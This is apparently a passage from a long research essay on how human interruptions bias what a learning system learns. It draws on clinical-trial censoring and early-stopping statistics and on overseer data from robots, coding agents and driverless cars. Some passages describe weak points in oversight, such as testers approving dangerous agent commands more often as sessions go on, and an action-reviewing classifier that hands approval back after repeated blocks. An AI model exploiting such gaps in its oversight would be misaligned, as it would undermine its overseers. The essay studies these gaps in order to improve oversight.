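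Weaker dependence does less damage if the learner knows about it. Suppose both states go uninterrupted in 10 percent of runs. The right weight for those runs is 10, and the ordinary estimate averages $0.1\times10\times2=2$. A learner that multiplied the two separate rates would use a weight of 4 and get 0.8. Armstrong therefore recommends using the probability of the whole run when decisions are linked. A human overseer would find that probability hard to supply, since they may well be stricter after letting one risky move pass.

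### Censoring weights in medicine

Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients stop the treatment that a trial is meant to test. The simple approach, *per-protocol analysis*, *censors* these patients, meaning that it discards their data from that point on. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* also discards those data but gives more weight to similar patients who stayed on the treatment. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes using this weighting in a cancer trial to adjust for control patients who switched to the new drug after their disease had progressed.

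If $p_k$ is the chance of leaving at visit $k$, given the patient's record so far, the weight of someone who is still there at visit $v$ is

$$W_v=\prod_{k=1}^{v}\frac{1}{1-p_k}.$$

When a learner's own policy would never choose the overseer's action, importance weighting gives interrupted runs a weight of zero. For each step without an interruption, it multiplies a run's weight by one over the chance of not being interrupted at that step.

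Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, give an example with 480 control patients who reach the second month of a trial. Half of them leave the assigned treatment for reasons unrelated to their health, and 60 of the remaining 240 have the event the trial counts. Weighting each of these 240 patients by 2 gives 120 events among 480 patients, which is what would have happened if nobody had left.

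In *Q-learning with censored data*, Goldberg and Kosorok (2012) built these weights into a version of Q-learning that picks a sequence of treatments to lengthen survival. They assume that censoring is independent of a patient's condition and survival time, and that the chance of remaining in the study until its end is above a fixed minimum. The first assumption fits a study that closes on a set date, but not an overseer who reacts to what the learner is doing.

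The general method allows censoring to depend on a patient's condition, under two main assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of staying in the study (*positivity*), and the data must include everything that affects both leaving and the outcome (*no unmeasured confounding*). For a learner, every situation must sometimes go uninterrupted, and the log must contain the reasons for intervening.

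The warehouse robot example shows what happens when either condition fails. As before, a dry outing earns 1, a wet one would earn 0.4 if nobody interrupted it, and it rains half the time, so going outside is worth 0.7 on average. The table covers 100 outings.

| Overseer interrupts | Rain in the log? | Uninterrupted outings | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wet outings | Yes | 50 dry, 10 wet | 1 if dry, 5 if wet | 0.7 |
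| 80% of wet outings | No | 50 dry, 10 wet | 1.67 for all | 0.9 |
| All wet outings | Yes | 50 dry | 1 if dry | 1 |

In the last row, there are no uninterrupted wet outings to represent the 50 that were interrupted, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0. The estimate is 1 whether a wet outing would have earned 0.4 or wrecked the robot if uninterrupted, and a million more outings would not change it.

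### When some situations are always interrupted

Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, compared the two methods in 18 main scenarios modelled on a trial of HIV treatment in children. With the right variables, weighting removed the bias in all but two scenarios, one of which had only 200 patients. In the other, patients were certain to leave their treatment once their health measurements reached a set level, and the bias was 1.5 percentage points, compared with base-case failure rates of 18.8 and 11.4 percent in the two groups. Per-protocol analysis was also badly biased in that scenario, but its overall error was slightly smaller because the weights add noise.

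*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* reports a worse failure of weighting in a simulation where doctors treated everyone above a strict risk threshold. Weighting was the worst of all the methods at measuring how well a model distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Near-certain outcomes also cause problems for reweighting. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of hospital records, 626 episodes had an estimated chance below 1 percent of including a particular blood test. Only three did include it, so those three have to represent all the rest. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce noise, but this can also undo the correction. For another blood test in the same study, weighting raised an estimated rate from 8.01 to 11.06 percent, and capping lowered it to 8.61.

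Xuan and colleagues point out that the two conditions tend to fail in different situations. Doctors often change a treatment when a measurement crosses a threshold, so the reason is in the data, but some patients are certain to change. Patients who decide for themselves are less predictable, which helps with positivity, but their reasons are often missing from the record. Overseers probably differ in a similar way. A program that blocks unsafe actions follows a rule that anyone can log, but it blocks the same action every time, while a person lets some cases through and may not be able to explain why.

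The program is easier to fix. If it lets a random 5 percent of cases through and logs that probability, the learner can give each of those cases a weight of 20. Like Orseau and Armstrong's cap, this is too risky where a single missed intervention could be disastrous.

### When the reasons are missing

No statistical test can confirm that the data include every reason that matters, but recording some of the reasons usually helps. In nearly all of Xuan and colleagues' scenarios, weighting with a missing variable was still less biased than per-protocol analysis. In the exception, two variables biased the result in opposite directions. Per-protocol analysis ignored both, and the errors nearly cancelled, leaving a bias of 0.003. Weighting for only one left a bias of 0.003 or −0.005, depending on which one.

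Wang and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes correct the bias without knowing why runs were interrupted, if it has a *shadow variable*. This is a recorded quantity that helps predict the hidden outcome but, once that outcome is known, doesn't help predict whether the record breaks off. They used it to estimate how the chance of a break depends on the unseen reward, and weighted the surviving steps accordingly. In the simulation with 500 runs, this reduced the bias from −0.598 to −0.016.

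They also tried it on 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis, from which they removed data to simulate the more alert patients leaving intensive care early. The shadow variable was the patient's previous alertness score. The estimated value of the doctors' own policy was 1.08 with the full data, fell to 0.50 with the incomplete data, and recovered to 0.99 after weighting. The standard errors were large, about 0.5 for the last two figures, but three other policies showed the same pattern.

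A radar reading that the safety driver never sees might serve as a shadow variable when the driver brakes for a cyclist the cameras missed. The reading carries information about what was on the road, and it can't have influenced the decision to brake.

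## What the records of clinical trials stopped early show

Calculations of stopping bias assume a hypothetical drug and stopping rule, but the size of the bias in practice depends on when real committees stop trials. In *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005) searched the medical literature up to November 2004 and found 143 trials that had ended early because the treatment seemed to work.

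On average, these trials had enrolled 63 percent of the planned patients. The median trial had recorded only 66 *events*, the deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes being counted. The median *relative risk*, the risk of an event with the new treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.53, so the typical treatment appeared to nearly halve the risk. Montori and colleagues consider effects of this size implausible. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects, and no trial with more than 195 events had a relative risk below 0.5.

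Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. With 66 events, the logarithm of the relative risk has a standard error of roughly $2/\sqrt{66}=0.25$, so the treatment must appear to cut the risk by half to reach a threshold of 2.80 standard errors. With 195 events, an apparent cut of a third is enough, and with 500 events, a cut of 22 percent is enough. A committee that looks early can therefore stop the trial only if the apparent effect is large, whether or not the effect is real. A treatment that really did halve the risk would usually cross the threshold before the trial reached 195 events.

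About a third of the trials either used no statistical stopping rule or didn't report one, and 129 of the 143 reported no adjustment for having stopped early. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that unplanned looks at the results after very few events carry a high risk of "catching the data at a random extreme".

Catalog of Bias describes a case where this may have happened. In 2001, a trial of recombinant human activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, stopped early because fewer treated patients were dying. A later trial did not confirm the benefit and raised concerns about bleeding. Even so, the drug stayed in treatment recommendations for several years and left the market only in 2010–11.

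### Stopped and completed trials on the same question

A single reversal could be due to chance. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) looked for a general pattern by matching 91 trials stopped early with 424 that were not. The trials covered 63 medical questions. Without seeing the results, reviewers judged whether trials were similar enough to compare.

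For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the completed ones. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, if completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20 percent, truncated trials of the same treatment would typically report a cut of 43 percent, and they would report a cut of 29 percent even if completed trials found no effect.

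On 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials combined showed no statistically significant benefit. Some of those 39 treatments may still work, since on a few of these questions the completed trials had recorded fewer than 20 events between them.

Large gaps, with a ratio below 0.75, occurred in truncated trials with fewer than 500 events. Bassler and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that has three shaded areas and give an average ratio for each. The areas are bounded by the size of the gap as well as the number of events, so the averages leave out many questions on which the trials agreed more closely. Averaging only the questions inside the areas reproduces all three published averages. The table also gives the averages over every question in each band, calculated from the results listed in the review.

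| Events in truncated trials | Published ratio | Questions included | Ratio over all questions | All questions in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 0.37 | 19 | 0.63 | 46 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Over 500 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.89 | 5 |

The gap still shrinks as events accumulate, but much less steeply than the published figures suggest.

Trials with a formal stopping rule showed a smaller gap, but the rule made no detectable difference once the analysis adjusted for the number of events. Bassler and colleagues conclude that a formal rule is not enough to prevent the bias, which seems right. A rule can still help, because a strict early threshold works partly by making a trial wait for more events. An analysis that holds the number of events fixed can't detect that benefit.

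### The critics' case

In July 2010, *JAMA* printed four critical letters and a reply under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor called the comparison a logical error. They likened it to a trial in which someone waits to see which patients do well and then assigns those patients to the treatment group. A trial's results determine whether it stops early, so the trials that stopped early were bound to look better.

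Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes also argued that bias is a property of a procedure and can't apply to a subset of its results. Even when a set of trials is right on average, the trials with the largest effects will tend to have large interim effects too, so they are the most likely to stop early, and the remaining trials will have lower results.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The critics mean the unconditional bias, which is small under a good plan, while Bassler and colleagues measured something close to the conditional bias. A doctor reading about one truncated trial needs to know the conditional bias.

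Completed trials are also a selected group, but this probably explains little of the gap. In the earlier example with one O'Brien–Fleming look, trials that stop overstate the effect by 70 percent and trials that continue understate it by 9 percent, so the stopped trials account for most of the 87 percent gap between the two groups. The understatement in completed trials should be smaller still in the review, where only 13 percent of them reported having a stopping rule. Trials that could not have stopped early are not in the completed group because of their results.

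Goodman and his co-signatories make a stronger case about pooled estimates. They argue that averages which include truncated trials have no meaningful bias, and that leaving those trials out would create bias. The two-look example supports them. If each trial counts in proportion to its size, a trial that stops halfway has half the weight of a full one, and the average over all the trials matches the true effect. Averaging by step is safe for a learner for the same reason. Without the truncated trials, the average is 9 percent too low, or 17 percent too low with Pocock's threshold. Schou and Marschner studied such exclusions with theory and simulation in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (2011). *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2023), a review of estimation methods, cites work by Schou and colleagues that found substantial bias from removing truncated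 trials and no large bias from including them.

In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argued that truncated trials often carry far more weight in real pooled estimates than theory predicts. One possible reason is a "freezing effect", in which an apparent success discourages further trials. Research on the question then stops on a high result, as the trial did. They also pointed to a second comparison in the original review, between truncated trials and all trials including the truncated ones, which gave a ratio of 0.85. This ratio is bound to be closer to 1 than the first, because each truncated trial contributes to the average it is compared with. They accepted that the best figure could be 0.71, 0.85 or something in between.

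Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, defended early stopping with examples. One trial, which tested adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer, stopped enrolling after 90 evaluable patients. After five years, 26 percent of the patients who had both treatments were alive, and none of those who had radiotherapy alone. They also pointed out a poor match in the review, which compared truncated trials of the drug trastuzumab after breast cancer surgery with three completed trials, two of which had treated metastatic disease. The reply noted that the ratio for all the cancer and blood disease trials was 0.75, close to the overall figure, so a few good examples don't show that cancer trials are exempt.

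The statistical defence of stopping early comes from a simulation by Freidlin and Korn, *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (2009). It found little distortion after the halfway point in trials that had enough patients and a well-designed plan made in advance. Many of the trials in Montori's survey reported no such plan.

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early overestimate benefits but thought this should have little influence on when to stop. Patients in the control group can't get back the months they spent without a life-saving drug, while the estimate can be adjusted afterwards. This is a good argument about stopping, but it relies on someone adjusting the estimate, which most published trials still don't do.

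The dispute has continued. Walter, a member of Bassler's team, later worked on *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* (2019), which derives formulas for the overestimate in trials stopped early and the underestimate in completed ones, which the critics had emphasised. Scott Berry, whose company designs adaptive trials, has since spent most of a podcast episode criticising the 2010 review.

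Better matching of truncated and completed trials could not by itself show whether stopping early caused the difference in their results, because nobody assigned the trials at random to stop or continue. Truncated trials were more than twice as likely to appear in a leading journal, and they may also have differed in patients or doses. The completed trials don't provide the true effect either. Trials with positive findings have nearly four times the odds of publication, so the published average is probably too favourable, and Bassler and colleagues think their ratio of truncated to completed results is conservative for that reason. Longer follow-up doesn't fully remove the bias. An earlier review by Korn's group found that the results of cancer trials stopped early seldom changed much with further follow-up, but the later results still include the patients whose good outcomes may have led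 to the stop by chance.

### A million simulated trials

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with a known true effect, based on a trial from Montori's survey that tested low-dose warfarin against blood clots. Each simulated trial had about 500 patients and a single look at the data, with a stopping threshold of 2.782 standard errors.

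Liu and Garrison based the true effects on the combined judgement of four doctors and four pharmacists about new drugs for common conditions. The experts expected half of such drugs to do nothing and 5 percent to do harm. They expected 39 percent to cut the risk by about 15 percent, as aspirin does, 5 percent to cut it by 35 percent, like a statin, and 1 percent to cut it by 60 percent, like warfarin. Liu and Garrison then added random variation around each value.

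About 4.7 percent of the simulated trials crossed the threshold and stopped early. The table compares them with trials that ran to the planned end without an interim analysis, and with large trials modelled on SPRINT, a blood-pressure study with over 9,000 participants. It includes only trials that found a significant benefit, and all its figures are medians.

| Type of trial | Events | Observed cut in risk | True cut in risk | Overestimate |
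|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, stopped early | 72 | 54.8% | 38.6% | 14.9 points |
| Typical, run to the end | 194 | 32.3% | 27.0% | 5.3 points |
| Large, stopped early | 588 | 28.1% | 26.0% | 2.3 points |

The number of events explained most of the difference between the three groups. The overestimate fell below 5 percentage points at around 250 events, whether or not the trial had stopped early. Liu and Garrison therefore suggest that trials of common treatments to prevent heart disease and stroke collect at least 250 events, and more if the treatment is unlikely to work. They advise researchers in other fields to run their own simulations. Bassler's group had suggested about 500 events.

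Stopping early explains only part of the difference between 14.9 and 5.3 points. Five times as many trials found a benefit when they ran to the end, including many that would not have crossed the stricter interim threshold. Freidlin and Korn compare trials stopped early with only the matching group of positive full-length trials, which is one reason their estimate of the damage is much smaller. They also assume that trials are large enough to detect the drug's effect, whereas half the drugs in the later simulation start from an expected effect of zero.

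In this simulation, a stricter threshold reduced the overestimate only a little, from 15.7 points at 2 standard errors to 14.5 at 3 and 11.1 at 4. In the two-look example, which had a single drug, a stricter threshold made the conditional bias worse because crossing it took more luck. When drugs differ, a strict threshold also screens out the weak ones, and here the two effects roughly cancel.

The results depend on what the experts believed about new drugs. The median overestimate rose to 23.9 points under more pessimistic assumptions and was 15.2 points under more optimistic ones. The direction of the effect was more reliable than its size, because fewer than 1 percent of the trials stopped for benefit had tested a harmful drug.

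### Stopping for futility or harm

Stopping a trial for futility tends to make the estimate of the treatment's effect too low. Halting a learner that is doing badly is more like stopping a trial for futility than stopping one for benefit, because it is also a response to poor results.

*Effect of Natriuretic Peptide-Guided Therapy on Hospitalization or Cardiovascular Mortality* (Felker, Anstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of GUIDE-IT, a heart failure trial. Doctors adjusted one group's drugs to lower a blood marker of the disease and gave the other group usual care. In July 2016, with about half the planned events recorded, the results met preset criteria for inefficacy. The monitoring board recommended stopping, and enrolment ended at 894 of the planned 1,100 patients. In each group, 164 patients died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with heart failure. The hazard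 ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.22, so the data fit anything from 21 percent fewer events to 22 percent more.

An earlier analysis of 11 trials found a 38 percent lower death rate with this approach. In GUIDE-IT the death rate was 14 percent lower, which was not statistically significant. Early stopping could have contributed to the gap, but so could the similar care the two groups received. Both had frequent visits and similar drug doses, and the marker fell by 53 percent with the new approach and 48 percent with usual care, compared with 44 and 5 percent in an earlier, successful trial. *Bias in natriuretic peptide-guided heart failure trials* also notes that the earlier positive trials were generally small, which may have biased their estimates.

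Later analyses have not settled whether GUIDE-IT missed a benefit. Catalog of Bias cites an analysis that included GUIDE-IT and found evidence of benefit, but not when restricted to trials with a low risk of bias. *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility* (2026) cites another, from 2018, which found 19 percent fewer hospital stays for heart failure but no reduction in deaths.

Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, collected 52 trials stopped for futility. They did not match these trials with completed ones, so there is no figure comparable to Bassler's 0.71. In earlier theoretical work, they predicted that the stopped trials underestimate the effect, possibly by a lot, while trials that continue past the interim analysis overestimate it slightly.

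The usual measure for these decisions is *conditional power*, the probability that the trial will reach a significant result if it continues. Suppose a drug works exactly as well as the trial's designers hoped, and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. At the halfway point, the committee assumes that the trend so far will continue, and stops the trial if conditional power is below 15 percent. About 13 percent of trials would stop, and on average they would show less than a fifth of the drug's true effect. The trials that continued would overstate the effect by about 6 percent on average. If the committee instead calculated conditional power from the effect the designers had hoped for, only 1.3 percent of trials would stop, but on average these would make the drug look harmful.

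Stopping for harm should also make a treatment look worse than it is, but examples are hard to interpret. The Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of combined hormone therapy in 2002 after an interim review found more breast cancer and no heart benefit. Use of hormone therapy then fell rapidly worldwide, according to Catalog of Bias. Later research showed that the risks depend on the type of hormone and on how soon after menopause a woman starts it. The problem was mostly that one group's results were applied to another, and it would have arisen even if the trial had run to its planned end.

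An underestimate is also less likely to be discovered. Doctors may go on using a treatment after its trial stops for benefit, and further trials can expose the exaggeration, as happened with the sepsis drug. But people tend to drop a treatment when its trial stops for futility, much as the warehouse robot stopped going outside after a wet start.

Trial committees are also like human overseers in that they often stop informally. Walter and colleagues found no predefined stopping rule in 30 of the 52 futility trials. They also cite a survey of 894 trial protocols, in which 46 trials stopped early for benefit or futility. In 37 of them, the decision did not come from a formal interim analysis or stopping rule. A statistician then has no threshold to use in correcting the estimate.

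## What observation shows about when people intervene

People who watch a learning system rarely have a written rule for when to step in. A safety driver or a programmer acts when something seems wrong. To find out what prompts them to intervene, researchers have recorded people supervising simulated robots, coding agents and driverless cars.

### Robots that stop making progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people with experience steering robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks, such as picking up a can. They watched two camera views and could take over the arm at any moment with a hand controller. Each person supervised each task once, which made 24 training sessions with about 2,000 runs and 200,000 steps.

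To judge the interventions, the researchers trained a separate, highly competent policy for each task and used its value estimates. People tended to take over after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising, or had fallen, over a stretch of steps. By the same estimates, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. Many simulated overseers, by contrast, step in whenever the learner's current action is much worse than the best one available.

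This may partly reflect the study's protocol. The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or progressing too slowly. If they were also instructed to do this, their behavior is less surprising.

The corrections themselves were poor. The researchers divided the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for human demonstrations of the task, where 1 is perfect. These averages look too large for single steps, since moving the wrong way once at twenty steps from the goal should only raise the ratio to about 1.1. Errors in the measure may have inflated them. The finding that interventions were worse than demonstrations is easier to believe, because it held for every participant. People also took over when the robot was already in trouble, which is a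 harder starting point than the beginning of a demonstration.

Measured as a whole, 83 percent of takeovers made slower progress than the yardstick policy would have, and 30 percent left the robot further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant.

People also corrected the robot towards strategies it did not end up using. For example, a robot can grasp an object from the left or the right, and a supervisor who sees only the current attempt doesn't know which side the policy will end up choosing. By the measure used, the final policy's actions were at least as good as the human ones in the same situations, although both succeeded only about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give corrections only a mild influence in their learning algorithm.

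### A model of the overseer

They turned the finding about timing into a simple model. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the yardstick's value for the situation at step $t$. The robot's recent progress is the change in this value over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

The overseer intervenes with probability $\alpha$ when $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and with a lower probability $\beta$ otherwise. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks, then tested the model on held-out human data.

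| Model of the overseer | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to a single poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model predicts interventions best, but more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms. Stalling is therefore only part of what makes people step in.

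A second experiment tested whether the model could stand in for people when researchers compare learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, in 48 training sessions. The algorithms ranked in the same order by final success rate with the progress model as with real people. The other two models gave different orders. For example, an algorithm that imitates corrections did better with the single-action model, and one that simply adds them to its data did better with random interventions.

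A random guess would have a 1 in 720 chance of putting all six algorithms in the right order, so the match is probably not luck. But the human ranking is uncertain, because it rests on eight sessions per algorithm. Two of the six algorithms failed to learn within the allotted time, so their order may depend on very small differences. Two others were versions of the researchers' own method. The result is a good reason to distrust experiments that use a single-action overseer, but it is weaker evidence that this replacement is reliable.

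### What a dependence on history does to the proofs

Orseau and Armstrong let the overseer's requests depend on the whole history, so their guarantee for Q-learning holds even when a person reacts to stalling. Armstrong's main proofs for importance weighting, however, assume that the overseer decides independently at each state. A stall lasts many steps, and someone who is about to intervene at one step is likely to intervene at the next, which violates this assumption. Langlois and Everitt's equations let an override depend on the learner's policy and the current state, but not on how the learner reached that state.

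History also makes interventions informative when it contains clues to something the learner can't see. Suppose the robot's gripper reaches the same spot above a can in 100 runs. In 50 of them it came straight there, and 80 percent of those runs would succeed if left alone. In the other 50 it has been hovering because the can is stuck to the table, and only 20 percent would succeed. If the robot's observations don't show that the can is stuck, the two cases look identical, and the right estimate of the chance of success from that spot without intervention is 0.5.

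Now let an overseer take over in 40 of the 50 stalled runs. The uninterrupted runs contain 42 successes, 40 from the smooth group and two from the stalled one. The estimate depends on what happens to the rest:

| Treatment of the 40 interrupted runs | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Score them as failures | 0.42 |
| Delete them | 0.70 |
| Credit the robot with the person's successes (75% of them) | 0.72 |
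| Delete them, but weight the ten remaining stalled runs by 5 | 0.50 |

The last row uses the weighting that medical trials use for patients who leave their treatment, so the log has to record which runs had stalled.

People may intervene because of something that happened in an earlier run. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people working with AI systems that operate websites, found that users often step in when the agent is stuck, but sometimes stop it in advance to prevent a mistake, especially on tasks they have had to repeat because of earlier errors. A log of the latest attempt would then show an agent doing nothing wrong when its user stopped it.

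### Programmers and coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, provide far more data. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (65 percent), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than the developer asked for (51 percent). All of these depend on what the developer wanted, which the agent may be unable to observe.

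Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from the company's own agent, Claude Code, to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which resembles the stalled robot. But 7 percent of interruptions came from users who already had enough help to carry on alone, another 7 percent from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5 percent from users who had changed their requirements. A learner that scored every interruption as a failure would be wrong about many of these. (A language model did the classifying, so the shares are approximate.)

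As people gain experience with the agent, they give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. People with about ten sessions interrupt 5 percent of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), and experienced users interrupt around 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

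That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten. Whatever the cause, training data drawn from these records would contain more interruptions from expert users even if the system's work for them were no worse.

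Approvals are weaker evidence than interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

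The refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If a learner lost one point for each refusal, it would lose 0.17 points on average for a dangerous command at the start of a session and 0.05 for the same command near the end. The command would appear to become safer as the overseer got tired. This bias can at least be corrected, since the number of earlier requests is in the log.

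Anthropic published these figures to argue for its own alternative, in which a program reviews each action. The program blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with code they cared about. Still, a general lack of interest would not easily explain the decline within sessions, unless interest also fell over time.

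The program became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Intervention rates from early 2026 therefore describe a form of oversight that many users no longer use. The program's behavior also depends on history, since it hands approval back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

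### Collisions that a driver prevented

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the car's record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, which is the outcome its developers want to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tried to recover these missing outcomes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained driver on board.

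For each takeover, the researchers placed the car's software in a simulation with the speed, position and sensor data from just before the driver acted, and let it continue. If the simulated car's path crossed the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that recording with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. They then checked whether the car and the other road user still touched.

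The cars had 18 real contacts with vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians, some of them trivial. The simulations added 29.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Struck by a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Counting only the real contacts leaves out more than half of the total and gives the wrong picture of the danger. Rear-end collisions make up 78 percent of the real contacts but 34 percent of all 47, while the share of angled collisions rises from 6 percent to 32 percent. This is probably because a safety driver can brake for a car that is pulling out of a side road, but can do little about one that runs into the back of a stationary taxi. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either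 vehicle were simulated.

Treating every takeover as a collision would be a much bigger mistake, because the simulation found no contact in more than 99.9 percent of takeovers. The 27 that did lead to simulated contact therefore imply a total of more than 27,000, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. A learner that counted every takeover as a crash would overestimate its crashes about a thousandfold, while one that ignored takeovers would miss most of the crashes it would have had.

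The simulated figures depend on assumptions about how other road users would react. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the taxi's lane at night. The simulated taxi braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour because Schwall and colleagues assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some takeovers they counted as harmless might have ended in a collision. Their model gives each road user a single fixed response, although reaction times vary.

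In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) at Nuro, another driverless-car company, replace the single response with a range. They simulate the same conflict with many reaction times and braking strengths, and weight each outcome by its probability. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, with a 20 percent chance of an injury, a 30 percent chance of property damage only and a 50 percent chance of no collision. Adding up the collision probabilities gives an expected number of collisions. On more than 300 reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from human driving, the method's total came within 1 percent of the real one. That is a good check on the model of human reactions, but it doesn't test whether the simulated car behaves like the real one after a takeover.

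Removing the driver shows directly what happens when nobody can intervene from the driver's seat. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined a million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, and found 20 contacts, none with a reported injury. The earlier count, including simulated contacts, was about eight per million miles. Comparing the two rates doesn't test the simulations, because the later miles came from different places and years.

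### Takeovers that seem unnecessary

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on drivers' reasons for intervening, based on a smaller test in Germany. An experimental van covered 236 kilometres on a route with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. People intervened 30 times, or about once every eight kilometres. In eight cases, the van had lost track of an object that was still there, and in one of these it accelerated towards a bus. In six, it had stopped behind vehicles parked in its lane and failed to go round them, so the intervention again followed a lack of progress.

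An expert who reviewed the recordings judged six of the 30 takeovers unnecessary. Five of these came as the van approached an object it had detected, and Seegert and colleagues suggest that the drivers didn't trust that it had. A learner that treated all 30 as evidence of its mistakes would be wrong one time in five, and would become too cautious around objects it already handled well.

But the expert had only the van's own data, so braking for a cyclist that the sensors missed would also have looked unnecessary. Seegert and colleagues note that the data leave out what drivers noticed or intended, and recommend interviewing them or having them record a short comment at the time. Without that, an overcautious driver and a better-informed one can leave identical records, even though the learner should learn only from the second.

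### What is missing from the logs

Some interrupted work never reaches a log. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected in another way, such as correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7 percent. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Because abandoned sessions may be missing from the collection, the researchers recalculated the average with missing sessions scored as zero. It would fall to 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions were missing, and to 51.2 if three tenths were.

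Scoring them as zero is a choice. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that in many, the user had ended the session before the agent could produce anything useful. A low rating in such a session reflects the early stop and is little evidence of how the work would have turned out.

How soon people give up also depends on their expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, users who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned 19 percent with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison controlled for the task's type and estimated value. Novices may give worse instructions, but some may also stop where an expert would have pushed on to a solution. The logs aren't enough to separate these explanations, and Anthropic doesn't observe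 what became of the work after a session ended.

Even a complete log of interventions, with the reason for each, would not show what the system would have learned without them. Waymo's simulations come closest, but they continue the same version of the software for a few seconds after a takeover. They estimate what that car would have done next, not how it would have driven a month later if it had learned from the outcome. In the robot study, each correction went into the training data and changed the policy that the same person was then watching, so the later interventions were partly a result of the earlier ones. Measuring the effect on learning would require training a second copy of the robot on the same task with a different pattern of interventions.

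## Experiments on how a learner should score an interrupted run

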